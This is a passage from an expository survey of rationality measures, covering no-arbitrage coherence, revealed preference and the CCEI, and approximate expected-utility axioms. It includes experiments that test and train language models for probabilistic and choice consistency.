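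Their agent faces an endless series of decisions. Each time it picks an option, estimates the reward and then receives a reward between 0 and 1. It also has a list of hypotheses, which are programs that each recommend an option and promise a reward. The agent is rational in their sense if it meets two conditions:

- *No overestimation.* Its estimates must not exceed its rewards on average in the limit.
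- *Coverage.* If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent must have tested it by following its recommendations, and the hypothesis must have fallen short of its promises by a total that grows without limit.

Suppose that on day t the agent can take either a sure payment of x dollars, which varies from day to day, or a ticket that pays $1 if the 2ᵗ-th binary digit of π is 1. The digit soon becomes too hard to calculate. One hypothesis always recommends the sure payment and promises x. The payment always matches the promise, so coverage requires the agent's estimate to be at least x from some day on. Another hypothesis always recommends the ticket and promises $0.49. If the agent can't predict the digits, its tests of this hypothesis will earn $0.50 on average, so its estimate must also be at least $0.49 from some day on. The same holds for every other promise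 below $0.50.

Because the agent isn't allowed to overestimate, it must also earn these amounts on average. To do so, it must on nearly all days take the ticket when x is below $0.50 and the sure payment when x is above $0.50. The agent learns to treat a digit it can't calculate as a coin toss. More generally, if the agent can quickly identify an option with a guaranteed payoff, its average reward will in the limit be at least that payoff. This protects it from Dutch books in the long run.

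Oesterheld and colleagues construct such an agent with an auction. In each round, every hypothesis bids the reward it promises, up to its wealth. The highest bidder makes the decision, pays its bid and collects the reward. Every hypothesis also receives a small allowance, for example 1/(n·i²) for the ith hypothesis in round n. Unlike the logical induction algorithm, this construction has a known running time, which is only slightly longer than the time allowed to the hypotheses. This is close to the best possible, because an agent that covers every hypothesis computable within some time limit must itself exceed that limit.

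How quickly the agent learns depends on the allowances. Wealth never becomes negative, so the agent's total overestimate can't exceed the total of the allowances. After 1,000 rounds, the average overestimate is therefore at most about 0.012. But suppose the first hypothesis reliably earns 0.4, the tenth reliably earns 0.5, and the others promise less than 0.4. The tenth must save more than 0.4 from its allowances before it can win an auction, which takes about 10¹⁷ rounds. Until then, the agent has a regret of 0.1 per round. A larger allowance of 1/(√n·i²) also satisfies the requirements and shortens the wait to about 430 rounds, but it raises the limit on the average overestimate after 1,000 rounds to about 0.10.

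The criterion also allows many different behaviours. When two agents that satisfy it play a game against each other, they can settle arbitrarily close to any outcome that gives each of them more than it could guarantee for itself. These outcomes include mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where each player does better by defecting whatever the other does.

### Bettors restricted to k claims

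*Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) limits how many claims a bettor may combine, rather than the bettor's computing time, which gives a finite, measurable criterion. The bettor may bet on at most k claims linked by a rule of inference, such as a claim and its negation for k = 2, with total stakes of at most $1. The largest profit the bettor can guarantee equals the largest incoherence within any one permitted group of claims. The proof applies the equality between sure loss and distance from coherence to each group separately.

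For a fixed k, a computer can check every group of k claims in polynomial time. A hundred claims contain 161,700 groups of three, each with at most eight combinations of truth values.

Suppose exactly one of three candidates will win an election, and an agent gives each a probability of 0.5, like the first of Schervish and colleagues' two bookmakers. A bettor who can use all three probabilities can guarantee a profit of a sixth of a dollar. But one limited to two at a time can't guarantee any profit, because any two are coherent. They would be correct if the third candidate had no chance.

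With ten candidates at 0.5 each, a bettor restricted to pairs still can't guarantee a profit. A bettor restricted to three claims can again guarantee about $0.17, and one using all ten can guarantee $0.40. The failure is abrupt because an agent can be perfectly coherent on pairs without being nearly coherent overall.

### Training language models against a bettor

Dragonevskiy argues that ordinary training on text creates a kind of incoherence that more data can't remove. Suppose half the text comes from an author who asserts a claim and half from an author who denies it. The first writes in a formal style 80% of the time and the second only 20%. A model that predicts this text perfectly will give the claim a probability of 0.8 in a formal context and 0.2 in an informal one. A bettor can sell the model a ticket that pays $1 if the claim is true, charging $0.80 in a formal context, and then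 buy it back for $0.20 in an informal one. The bettor keeps $0.60 whether or not the claim is true.

When a user decides how to phrase a question, the phrasing is not evidence about whether the claim is true, so the model's answer should not depend on it. One could object that the model has made no mistake, because style is evidence about who is writing. Dragonevskiy accepts this only as a point about predicting text.

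Measurements on four small open-weight models fit this argument. Within a single question format, the median sure loss was at most 0.024 per dollar staked. Across Russian yes-or-no questions and English true-or-false questions, the average guaranteed profit was 0.151 for the 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, 0.021 for the 3-billion version and 0.064 for the 7-billion version. The 7-billion version was almost perfectly coherent about capital cities, but its median sure loss was 0.43 on comparisons of mountain heights and 0.48 on comparisons of river lengths.

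Dragonevskiy then trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model on facts, with and without a penalty equal to the profit of the best bettor restricted to pairs. On new questions, the median sure loss on a claim and its negation was 0.331 without the penalty and 0.003 with it. But two of the four penalised runs collapsed, and their accuracy on questions about chains of comparisons fell to chance. In a collapsed run, the model either gave every claim a probability of 0.5 or gave extreme probabilities that agreed with each other but not with the facts.

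Adding a penalty for inaccurate probabilities on claims whose truth was known made training much more reliable. In ten new runs with both penalties, the median sure loss on negations was 0.0015, compared with 0.282 in ten runs with neither. Factual accuracy was 84.8% with both penalties and 83.2% with neither, and eight of the ten runs with both passed a stability test that Dragonevskiy had set in advance. The accuracy penalty alone lowered the loss on negations to 0.118 but did not reduce the inconsistency between question formats. Adding the bettor cut the average profit from that inconsistency from 0.137 to 0.041.

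Dragonevskiy predicted that training against bettors restricted to pairs would not improve coherence on groups of three. This was only partly right. Conjunctions showed no clear improvement in the first experiment, but in the ten later runs the average sure loss on transitivity (if A is older than B and B is older than C, then A is older than C) fell from 0.0036 in the original model to 0.0015. The election example shows that such a gain is not guaranteed.

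One of four runs with the same settings on the 7-billion-parameter model collapsed, and its factual accuracy fell to 51%. Dragonevskiy then tried a weaker bettor penalty in two runs and a stronger accuracy penalty in two others, and none of these four runs collapsed.

Even before this training, the 7-billion-parameter model had a median sure loss of only 0.0001 within a single format, but it was also nearly certain of almost everything. Dragonevskiy measured confidence on a scale from 0, for a probability of 0.5, to 1, for a probability of 0 or 1. For every type of question, at least 90% of the model's answers scored 0.70 or more, meaning it was at least about 95% sure. The 1.5-billion-parameter model mostly scored between 0.3 and 0.7. Certainty can make even wrong answers coherent, so part of the apparent gain in coherence with size is a gain in confidence. SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter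 model from another family, was much more confident about real subjects than about invented ones, where it could not have known the answer.

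## Measuring how close choices are to utility maximisation

Economists check an agent's preferences for contradictions, much as betting tests check its beliefs, by giving it money to spend. The agent sees a budget and a list of prices, decides how much of each good to buy, then repeats this at other prices. In 1967 Sydney Afriat proved exactly when a utility function can explain all of the agent's choices.

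*On the Meaning of the Critical Cost Efficiency Index* (Echenique, 2022) gives an example with two goods, here called rice and beans. A shopper has $1 to spend each day. On Monday rice costs $0.50 a kilo and beans cost $1, and the shopper buys 0.4 kilos of rice and 0.8 of beans. On Tuesday the prices are swapped, and the shopper buys a kilo of rice and no beans. Monday's basket would have cost only $0.80 on Tuesday, so buying the rice instead suggests that the shopper prefers Tuesday's basket. But Tuesday's basket would have cost only $0.50 on Monday, so Monday's choice suggests the opposite preference. If more food is always better, no utility function fits both choices.

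### Afriat's theorem

A chosen bundle is revealed preferred to every other bundle the agent could have afforded at the time. The preference is strict if the other bundle would have left money unspent. The generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP) forbids any cycle of revealed preferences with at least one strict step, like the shopper's cycle from Monday's basket to Tuesday's and back.

Afriat's theorem is that a finite set of choices satisfies GARP exactly when some utility function gives each chosen bundle at least as much utility as anything else the agent could afford at the time. The function must rise with quantity, since one that gave every bundle the same utility would fit any choices. Krishnamurthy (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization*, points out that if any such function fits, then a continuous and concave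 one fits too, so no finite number of choices can show that an agent's utility function lacks these properties. Checking GARP is fast, taking time proportional to the cube of the number of choices.

People who make many choices rarely satisfy GARP. Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2026), in *Ever since Ellsberg*, note that rich data on one person almost always contain some violations. Aguiar and Kashaev (2026), in *GARP-EFM*, found that only 20 of 154 people satisfied GARP in an experiment where each person chose from 50 budgets with three goods.

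### The critical cost efficiency index

In 1973 Afriat proposed a way to measure how far choices are from utility maximisation. A bundle counts as revealed preferred to another only if the other would have cost at most a fraction e of what the agent spent. Lowering e removes comparisons, and the critical cost efficiency index (CCEI) is the highest e below which no forbidden cycle remains. The shopper's first comparison holds when e is at least 0.5, and the second when e is at least 0.8. The cycle needs both, so it breaks when e falls below 0.8, and the CCEI is 0.8. We can take ε to be 1 − CCEI, as a fraction of the budget.

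Polisson and Quah (2024) explain in *Rationalizability, Cost-Rationalizability, and Afriat's Efficiency Index* that choices contain no forbidden cycle at level e exactly when some continuous, increasing utility function gives every chosen bundle at least as much utility as any bundle costing at most a fraction e of what the agent spent.

The proof builds the function. Each choice t gets a utility level φₜ and a positive number λₜ, which is roughly the value of an extra dollar. The utility of a bundle is then the smallest, over all choices t, of

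φₜ + λₜ × (cost of the bundle at the prices of choice t − e × amount spent on choice t).

If a bundle costs at most a fraction e of what the agent spent on choice t, the bracket is zero or negative, so the bundle's utility is at most φₜ. When there are no forbidden cycles, we can pick the levels so that the bundle the agent chose in choice t has utility of at least φₜ.

For the shopper and e = 0.79, one such function is the smaller of r/2 + b − 0.5 and 29(r + b/2 − 0.79), where r and b are kilos of rice and beans. It gives Monday's basket a utility of 0.29 and Tuesday's a utility of 0. On each day, no basket that cost $0.79 or less has a higher utility than the one the shopper bought.

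No utility function can score above 0.8, because under any of them the shopper could have saved at least 20% on one of the two days. If the function ranks Monday's basket at least as high as Tuesday's, the shopper could have bought Monday's basket on Tuesday and saved 20%. If it ranks Tuesday's basket higher, the shopper could have bought that basket on Monday and saved 50%.

Afriat's theorem thus weakens gradually as choices become less consistent, and its approximate version is an exact equivalence at every level of e, much like the equality between sure loss and incoherence. But e limits only how much money is wasted, and because utility has no fixed scale here, this doesn't generally limit how much utility is lost. If the fitted function doubles whenever all quantities double, the agent gets at least a fraction e of the best utility available. With other functions, an agent that wastes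 5% of its budget could lose a great deal of utility.

A CCEI near 1 also isn't enough to predict what an agent will buy. Suppose an agent wants only the largest total quantity of two equivalent brands, one priced at $1.00 and the other at $1.01, and the two prices swap from day to day. If it always buys the more expensive brand, its CCEI is 0.99, although a perfect maximiser with the same goal would always buy the cheaper one. As with the two actions worth 1.00 and 0.99, the agent gets nearly the maximum value while making the wrong choice.

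### Other indices

The CCEI shrinks every budget by the same fraction. Varian's index allows a different fraction for each budget and adds up or averages the smallest adjustments that remove all violations. Shrinking the shopper's Tuesday budget by 20% is enough to remove the violation, so the average adjustment is 10%. The Houtman–Maks index is the largest number of choices that together satisfy GARP, here one out of two.

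The money pump index measures how much a trader could extract by selling the agent upgrades around a cycle. On Monday the shopper passed up Tuesday's basket, which was $0.50 cheaper, so a trader could charge $0.50 to exchange Tuesday's basket for Monday's. By the same reasoning, the trader could charge $0.20 on Tuesday for the reverse exchange. The total of $0.70 is 35% of the $2 spent. When there are several cycles, economists usually report the mean or median index.

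Computing the CCEI takes only a search over e with a GARP check at each step. Varian's index and the Houtman–Maks index are harder to compute, although Kader (2026, *Tractable Estimation of the Money Pump Index*) notes that integer-programming software usually computes them quickly. Computing the mean money pump index is NP-hard, and with 25 choices there are about 1.2 trillion possible cycles of length ten. Kader estimates the mean by sampling small sets of cycles from which all the others can be built. This took seconds for 396 households whose grocery purchases violated GARP.

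Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, points out that money pump indices can jump when a choice changes slightly, whereas the CCEI is continuous. Suppose the shopper had bought 0.68 kilos of rice and 0.66 of beans on Monday. That basket would have cost $1.01 on Tuesday, so there is no cycle and the money pump index is 0. With 0.66 kilos of rice and 0.67 of beans, the basket would have cost $0.995 on Tuesday, which creates a cycle. The money pump index rises to 0.2525 because the trader can now also collect the $0.50 from Monday, but the CCEI falls only from 1 to 0.995. The Houtman–Maks index also jumps, since it counts whole choices.

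The CCEI can be 1 even when choices violate GARP, as a basket between these two shows. Two thirds of a kilo of each good would have cost exactly $1 on Tuesday. Choosing that basket violates GARP, but the slightest reduction in e removes the comparison, so the CCEI is still 1.

### What a score of 0.8 means

Most empirical papers interpret a CCEI of 0.8 to mean that the consumer wastes 20% of their income. Echenique objects that wasting money means you could have got the same thing for less, and it isn't clear what the same thing would be. It can't be utility, because no utility function fits the choices. If it means the same baskets, the saving isn't 20%. Buying both baskets at Tuesday's prices would have cost $1.80 instead of $2, a saving of 10%, and buying each at the other day's prices would have cost $1.30, a saving of 35%.

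Polisson and Quah reply that the index does measure overspending if we state the claim carefully. For any well-behaved utility function, there is at least one choice where the agent could have reached the same utility for almost 20% less, and for some such function the possible saving is never materially more than 20%. They don't count savings from moving baskets between periods. Suppose someone buys one unit each of two foods in an ordinary week, when each unit costs $1, and two units of each in a festive week, when each unit costs $2. Swapping the baskets would cut total spending from $10 to $8, but wanting more food in a festive week isn't a mistake, and the original choices satisfy GARP.

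This settles what the number means. Echenique had recommended an earlier version of Polisson and Quah's wording, so the two sides agree on the mathematics. They still disagree about whether the number ranks agents by how rational they are.

Both papers also mention Paweł Dziewulski's 2020 interpretation, in which the index measures how well a consumer can tell similar bundles apart. The consumer has stable preferences but notices only differences above some threshold, and so may miss a slightly better bundle. A score just below 1 would then be little cause for concern. This interpretation is less convincing when an agent's preferences change from one choice to the next.

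Echenique's sharpest example of this involves two consumers, Alice and Bob, who each have $1 to spend on two goods in each of ten periods. In odd periods the first good costs $1/3 and the second costs $1. In even periods both cost $0.50. Each consumer has two sets of preferences, one that puts 90% of the money into the second good and one that puts 90% into the first. Alice follows the first set for nine periods and the second only in period ten, while Bob switches every period. Bob's preferences are far less stable, yet both have a CCEI of 0.8, because one contradiction between the two sets is enough to produce that score.

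Other indices separate Alice and Bob. Alice's choices become consistent if we drop one of them, but we have to drop five of Bob's. Varian's index gives an average adjustment of 4% for Alice and 10% for Bob. A tester who reports only the CCEI therefore can't distinguish an agent that contradicts itself once from one that does so often, if their worst contradictions are equally large.

In another of Echenique's examples, the less stable agent gets the higher score. A consumer spends everything on the first two of four goods one day and everything on the other two the next. If the consumer splits the money evenly within each pair, the CCEI is about 0.42. With a 90–10 split it is about 0.48, although the two days' spending shares are further apart in straight-line distance. The money pump index ranks the two cases in the same order as the CCEI. Unlike the comparison of Alice and Bob, though,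 this example depends on how we measure instability. In both cases the consumer moves all the money from one pair of goods to the other, so both are equally unstable if we add up the absolute changes in spending shares.

### How easily random choices pass

A high score is only informative if a careless agent would have scored lower. If each budget lies entirely inside the next, no choices can violate GARP. The shopper's two budgets do cross, but they still make a weak test. A cycle requires spending at most a third of the money on rice on Monday and at least two thirds on Tuesday. Someone who divided each day's dollar at random would do both only one time in nine, and would otherwise get a perfect score.

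The GARP test gets stronger with more budgets but weaker with more goods. Crawford and Tian (2026) prove in *The Empirical Content of Revealed Preference in High Dimensions* that for a fixed number of budgets, the share of all possible choices that satisfy GARP approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of goods grows, provided that relative prices stay bounded and keep varying. To complete a cycle that violates GARP, an agent has to concentrate its spending on goods that are cheaper at another choice's prices, and random spending over many goods is nearly always spread too evenly to do this.

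The effect is already large with a moderate number of goods. Crawford and Tian simulated random choices at prices that varied about as much as those in a record of Denver grocery purchases. With ten budgets, over 90% of random choices satisfied GARP once there were nine goods. With fifty budgets, the share still reached 95% at twenty goods. Assuming that the agent treats groups of goods separately makes the test stricter. With 24 goods and ten budgets, nearly all random choices passed the ordinary test, but at most 7% passed the stricter test with six groups of four goods.

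The usual safeguard is to compare an agent with random choosers, but Echenique shows that this comparison can miss differences between tests. Suppose an agent puts 98% of its money into the second of three goods one day and 98% into the third the next. If the second good is the cheap one on the second day, the CCEI is about 0.2. If the first good is cheap instead, there is no violation. Random choosers score the same on both pairs of budgets because the pairs differ only in which goods have which prices. An agent's score therefore depends on the particular set of budgets as much as on the agent.

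### Budget tests of language models

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, ran the first such test on GPT-3.5-Turbo, a model behind the original ChatGPT. The model divided 100 points between two goods in each of 25 tasks with different prices. Each of the four settings used a different pair of goods: two risky assets; money now and money in a month; money for itself and money for a stranger; or meat and tomatoes. Chen and colleagues repeated each set of 25 tasks 100 times and gave the same tasks to 347 people. The model's average CCEI was above 0.997 in all four settings, higher than the human averages and much higher than random choice would produce.

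Rewording the prices lowered the score considerably, even though the budgets stayed the same. The original tasks stated how many units one point would buy, and the reworded ones stated how many points one unit cost. Offering eleven fixed options instead of a free choice also lowered the score. This second drop is not necessarily a failure of the model, because a perfect maximiser can violate GARP when it has only a few options. But people faced the same options, and Chen and Liu's later summary, *The emergence of economic rationality of GPT* (2025), reports that both changes lowered human scores much less.

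In *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025) repeated the risk and sharing tasks with four newer models, again with 25 budgets and 100 repetitions. The average CCEIs were as follows.

| | Risk | Sharing |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.000 | 0.994 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1.000 | 0.999 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.980 | 0.994 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.953 | 0.968 |
| Human averages in comparable experiments | 0.881–0.980 | 0.860–0.967 |

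Random choosers scored significantly lower than all four models, so the test had some power. The scores also depended on how Wang and colleagues presented the tasks. Putting all 25 tasks into one prompt, or offering 21 fixed options, made the two small models less consistent, while GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 remained consistent when they saw all the tasks at once. Andrews and Sarkar, by contrast, found that asking everything at once made probabilities more coherent. One reason may be that the standard version of the budget test, unlike the probability test, already let the models see and imitate their earlier answers.

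Evidence on assigned roles is mixed. Wang and colleagues found that telling a model to act as a person of a certain age, sex or occupation had no effect. Andrews cites a 2025 study by Wen in which roles such as "biotechnology expert" made models violate GARP substantially more often.

Near-perfect scores show fairly little. A program that puts 50 points on each good every time, without reading the prices, gets a CCEI of 1, because maximising the product of the two quantities would lead to the same choices. A program that always puts everything on the good with the better exchange rate also gets a CCEI of 1. With two goods, a model can pass by following one simple rule. A model that satisfies GARP in the tasks about risk may still not maximise expected utility, which is a stricter condition. These models all date from 2025 or earlier, so their scores are a poor guide to the strongest systems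 of late 2026.

### The index as a training penalty

Andrews proposes training models to reduce the penalty 1 − CCEI. A computer can generate any number of budgets, have the model choose from each, and calculate the penalty without anyone labelling the right answers. The CCEI's continuity is an advantage over the money pump index for training, because a small improvement in the choices should not make the penalty jump.

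When there are exact ties, a model could reach a penalty of zero and still violate GARP. Andrews proves that random prices remove this problem. Suppose the tester draws each set of prices independently from a continuous distribution, the model spends its whole budget, and each choice depends only on the prices and income in that task, with income fixed or drawn independently of the prices. Then with probability 1, the CCEI equals 1 exactly when the choices satisfy GARP. A tie requires the bundle from one task to cost exactly the whole budget at the prices of another. For any given bundle, the prices that meet this condition have probability zero under a continuous distribution. Without ties, each bundle in a cycle costs strictly less than the relevant budget. The cycle would therefore survive if every budget were slightly smaller, so the CCEI must be below 1.

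Actual tests only approximate these conditions. Prices in a prompt have a limited number of decimal places, so exact ties are rare but possible. Letting a model see its earlier choices, as Wang and colleagues' standard version does, also violates the requirement that each choice depend only on the current task. A tester can fix this by using a new session for each budget, and can check the finished choices for ties.

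Andrews stresses that consistency does not limit which preferences a model has, and would use the penalty only alongside other training signals. A model could remove the penalty by adopting a rule that ignores the question, like the program that always splits its points evenly or Dragonevskiy's collapsed models. Andrews reports no training runs, so how often this would happen is unknown.

Andrews expects the penalty to have more effect in richer settings than the two-good tasks of 2023. Crawford and Tian's theorem suggests that these settings should have more budgets rather than more goods. A model choosing among fifty products could satisfy GARP almost by chance, leaving the penalty nothing to correct.

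Aguiar and Kashaev raise further objections. The penalty might disturb the training algorithm in unexpected ways, someone has to decide how heavily to weight it, and a 2022 study by Nitsch and colleagues found that the CCEI is highly sensitive to how the measurement is set up. Aguiar and Kashaev instead use GARP to produce training data. They generated 50,000 artificial shoppers by drawing random purchases and keeping only those that created no GARP violation. They then used this data to train Chronos-2, Amazon's model for forecasting time series. The trained model predicted the choices of the 154 people in the experiment with 31% less error for the next choice and 17–18% less over the next five to fifteen.

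This worked even though those people had an average CCEI of only 0.870, so a theory of perfect maximisers can help to predict the choices of imperfect ones. The result doesn't show that the forecasting model's own choices are consistent, which is what Andrews's penalty is meant to encourage. The experiment also had just three goods. With dozens of goods, nearly every random history would pass the filter, and the model would learn little from the artificial shoppers beyond how to stay within a budget.

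## Expected-utility axioms that nearly hold

An agent passes a budget test if any utility function at all fits its choices. Maximising expected utility is harder, because the utility of a lottery has to equal the average utility of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms pick out exactly the preferences that meet this requirement. Stated in full, for all lotteries X, Y and Z, they are:

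- *Completeness.* The agent finds X at least as good as Y, or Y at least as good as X, or both.
- *Transitivity.* If it finds X at least as good as Y, and Y at least as good as Z, it finds X at least as good as Z.
- *Independence.* If it strictly prefers X to Y, it also strictly prefers a chance p of X to the same chance of Y, when it gets Z otherwise.
- *Continuity.* If it strictly prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some gamble between X and Z is better than Y, and another is worse.

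If an agent's preferences violate even one of the four axioms, no assignment of utilities fits them. If they satisfy all four, we can choose the utilities of two outcomes freely, like the freezing and boiling points on a temperature scale, and the preferences determine the rest.

An agent can lack one of these properties altogether, or have it only approximately. The main dispute about agents that lack one concerns completeness.

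### Agents with incomplete preferences

Elliott Thornley argues in *There are no coherence theorems* that an agent can have incomplete preferences and still avoid every dominated strategy, meaning one that is worse by the agent's own standards than another available strategy. Suppose an agent can have either a Fabergé egg or its long-lost wedding album, and prefers neither to the other. If it were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make it prefer the egg. If it still has no preference with the dollar added, it has what Thornley calls a preferential gap. It will still pick one if it has to, but its choice doesn't reveal a preference.

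An agent with gaps could lose money to a money pump that Thornley credits to Ruth Chang, but its preferences don't force it to. Suppose the agent owns the egg and may swap it for the album, then swap the album for the egg minus a dollar. It has a gap between the options at each step, so it might accept both swaps and end up a dollar poorer. Thornley's agent avoids this by never choosing an option that it strictly disprefers to one it turned down earlier. Having given up the egg, it refuses the egg minus a dollar and keeps the album.

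Thornley also proves that the rule never makes an agent act against its preferences if the agent knows which trades are coming, can predict its own later choices and has transitive strict preferences. Such an agent gives up A for a later choice between B and C only if at least one of them is not worse than A. Suppose the agent gave up A, and the rule then excluded B for being worse than A, forcing the agent to take C even though it prefers B to C. By transitivity, C would also be worse than A, so the agent would not have given up A.

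In a 2022 book, the philosopher Johan Gustafsson defended all four axioms with money pumps. His arguments for transitivity, independence and continuity assume that preferences are complete, so they fail if completeness fails.

One reply is that Thornley's rule isn't enough when chance decides which trade the agent is offered. Suppose a coin toss gives the agent the egg on heads and the album on tails, and someone then offers to swap its item for the other one plus a dollar. The agent has a gap either way, so it may refuse in both cases without breaking the rule. But accepting in both cases would have given it the same even chance of egg or album, plus a dollar. To avoid this loss, it has to plan before the toss to accept in at least one case, and then stick to the plan.

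A stronger reply is that planning of this kind makes the agent behave like an expected-utility maximiser. Suppose its preferences come from several utility functions, say one for beauty and one for sentiment, and it prefers one lottery to another only when all of them agree. If it can also choose between plans at random, then any plan that no other plan beats on every function maximises some weighted sum of the functions. Someone who watched the agent carry out one such plan couldn't distinguish it from an agent with complete preferences. Thornley's conclusion still holds, because the agent's preferences don't fix the weights and it may use different ones in its next decision problem. But the difference between the two kinds of agent matters little for predicting what an agent will do over one long plan.

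Incompleteness is a small violation only when a small improvement to either option would create a preference. If adding two dollars to either the egg or the album would always make the agent prefer that option, treating the agent as indifferent misjudges it by at most two dollars, but if no sum would be enough, the error has no bound in dollars.

### Utility that is nearly linear in probabilities

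Most people violate independence in an example that goes back to Maurice Allais. In a version that Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky ran in 1979, 80% of people preferred a sure 3,000 pounds to an 80% chance of 4,000. But 65% preferred a 20% chance of 4,000 to a 25% chance of 3,000. If u is utility and u(0) = 0, the first preference means u(3,000) > 0.8 × u(4,000). Dividing both sides by four gives 0.25 × u(3,000) > 0.2 × u(4,000), which contradicts the second preference.

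Chambers and Echenique (2025), in *Decision theory and the "almost implies near" phenomenon*, point out that a small change in probability removes the contradiction. Under a standard formula for how people distort probabilities, raising the 25% chance to 27% reverses the second preference.

For their theorem, Chambers and Echenique match each lottery with an equally good gamble between the best and worst prizes. If a lottery is as good as a 60% chance of the best prize, its value is 0.6. An expected-utility maximiser values every mixture of lotteries at their probability-weighted average, so an even mixture of lotteries worth 0.6 and 0.2 is worth exactly 0.4. Chambers and Echenique let the value of a mixture differ from this average by up to ε. Since the values are probabilities, so is ε, and an experimenter can measure it. They still assume that completeness, transitivity and continuity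 hold exactly.

They prove that with n possible prizes, the agent's values lie within (n−1)ε of an expected-utility function that gives every sure prize the same value as the agent does. The bound follows because a lottery over n prizes can be built in n−1 steps, mixing in one prize at a time, and each step adds an error of at most ε. Conversely, an agent whose utility is within ε of an expected-utility function satisfies the relaxed axiom with 4ε in place of ε.

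We can improve this bound with older mathematics. In 1952, Hyers and Ulam showed in *Approximately convex functions* that, in finitely many dimensions, a function that satisfies the definition of convexity to within ε is close to a convex function. Dilworth, Howard and Roberts, in *Extremal Approximately Convex Functions and the Best Constants in a Theorem*, found the smallest multiple of ε that bounds this distance. A nearly linear function is nearly convex, and so is its negative, so their bound also limits how far the agent's values can be from expected utility.

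| Number of prizes | Building one prize at a time | Dilworth and colleagues' constant |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1ε | 1ε |
| 3 | 2ε | 1.67ε |
| 10 | 9ε | 3.4ε |
| 1,000 | 999ε | 9.98ε |
| 1,000,000 | 999,999ε | 19.95ε |

The constant grows like the logarithm of the number of prizes because we can split a lottery in half repeatedly instead of removing one prize at a time. For any particular lottery, the bound is ε times the smallest average number of yes-or-no questions needed to find out which prize came up.

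The logarithm is unavoidable, as the example of an agent that enjoys surprise shows. Suppose that besides the best and worst prizes there are 1,024 prizes that the agent values at 0.5 each, and that it adds ε to the value of a lottery for each bit of uncertainty about which prize it will get. An even lottery over the 1,024 prizes has 10 bits of uncertainty, so the agent values it at 0.5 + 10ε, although no mixture of two lotteries violates the averaging rule by more than ε. If ε = 0.01, the agent values the lottery at 0.6 instead of 0.5.

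If the number of prizes is unlimited, a small ε no longer guarantees that some expected-utility function fits the agent's values closely. However small ε is, enough prizes will raise the value of the even lottery to 0.9, and then no expected-utility function comes within 0.2 of the agent's value for every lottery. For ε = 0.01 this takes 2⁴⁰ prizes, about a trillion, which is the number of outcomes that forty yes-or-no facts can describe. *Seven views on approximate convexity and the geometry of K-spaces* (Cabello Sánchez, Castillo and Papini, 2005) uses a similar function to show that with infinitely many outcomes and no cap on the values, a nearly linear function can be infinitely far from every linear one.

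Economists have therefore recently begun to apply stability results to preferences. Chambers and Echenique also cover choices with unknown probabilities and choices over time. *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) considers a society that slightly violates the Pareto principles, which tie its preferences to unanimous agreement among its members. The paper shows that such a society still ranks lotteries by approximately a weighted sum of its members' utilities.

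In some settings, small violations of an axiom are impossible. Chambers and Echenique show that if an agent's ranking of uncertain money payoffs stays the same when all the payoffs double, then an agent that satisfies independence to within a fixed amount must satisfy it exactly. Each doubling of the payoffs would also double any violation, so repeated doubling would eventually push it past that amount.

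If an agent's values are within δ of an expected-utility function, the agent loses at most 2δ by choosing according to that function, by the same argument as in the two-action example. But δ is a fraction of the distance between the best and worst prizes. If the worst prize is death, most everyday choices involve differences far smaller than 0.01 on this scale, so we can learn nothing about them from an ε of 0.01.

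### How far beliefs or prices must move

Echenique, Imai and Saito (2021), in *Approximate Expected Utility Rationalization*, measure departures from expected utility using purchases. Suppose a ticket that pays $1 if a fair coin lands heads costs 20 cents, one that pays $1 on tails costs 40 cents, and an agent buys 10 heads tickets and 30 tails tickets. No risk-averse expected-utility maximiser would buy more tails tickets than heads tickets, because tails tickets cost more and are no more likely to pay out. Yet the critical cost efficiency index (CCEI), which measures how closely choices fit the maximisation of some utility function, is 1, its highest value, because a single choice can't form a revealed-preference cycle.

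The purchase would make sense if the agent thought tails twice as likely as heads. Echenique and colleagues allow the relative probability of any two outcomes to change by a factor of up to 1 + e, separately in each choice. Their measure, e\*, is the smallest e for which a single increasing, concave utility function for money then explains everything the agent bought. In the example, e\* is 1. They prove that e\* would be the same if they instead let the agent misread relative prices or changed how much it values money in each outcome, so e\* doesn't show which kind of error the agent made.

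"Approximate Expected Utility Rationalization" measures a person's distance from expected utility by a number *e*, where 1 + *e* is the smallest factor by which the odds must be distorted to explain their choices. The paper applies this measure to three experiments in which people in the Netherlands and the United States divided points between two equally likely accounts under 25 different budgets. Only five of 3,724 people fitted risk-averse expected utility exactly. Among the others, the median *e* was 2.7, 2.5 and 2.1 in the three experiments, so explaining a typical person's choices means distorting the odds by a factor of more than three in at least one choice. Younger people, people in work and people who did well on cognitive tests tended to be closer to expected utility.

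The CCEI predicted e\* poorly. The correlation between them was between −0.11 and −0.35, and e\* varied as much among people with a perfect CCEI as among everyone else. Many people with a perfect CCEI had put more points into the more expensive account at least once, which is a mistake under any increasing utility function for money when the accounts are equally likely to pay out.

e\* can be large even when a mistake costs little. An agent that buys 20 of each ticket in the coin example has an e\* of 0, but if it buys 20 heads tickets and 20.01 tails tickets, e\* rises to 1. The measure also depends on the worst choice, but Echenique and colleagues found the same general patterns after dropping each person's one or two worst mistakes. When they tested whether misread prices could explain the data, they could reject expected utility for at most 30%, 11% and 21% of people in the three experiments.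 These figures depend heavily on how much misreading one considers plausible.

### Axiom tests on language models

Andrews summarises a 2025 study by Mazeika and colleagues as finding that larger language models mostly satisfy the expected-utility axioms but sometimes have unappealing goals. Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, wrote a separate test for each axiom:

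- *Completeness.* They asked each question twice with the options in opposite orders, for example $100 today or $105 tomorrow, and counted how often the model chose the same option.
- *Transitivity.* They asked about every pair from a set of three options and counted the sets without a cycle.
- *Continuity.* The model chose between a sure $20 and a gamble between $30 and $10. As the chance of $30 rose from 0 to 100% in steps of five points, the model should have switched only once.
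- *Independence.* They checked whether a preference between two options survived when they mixed both with the same third option.

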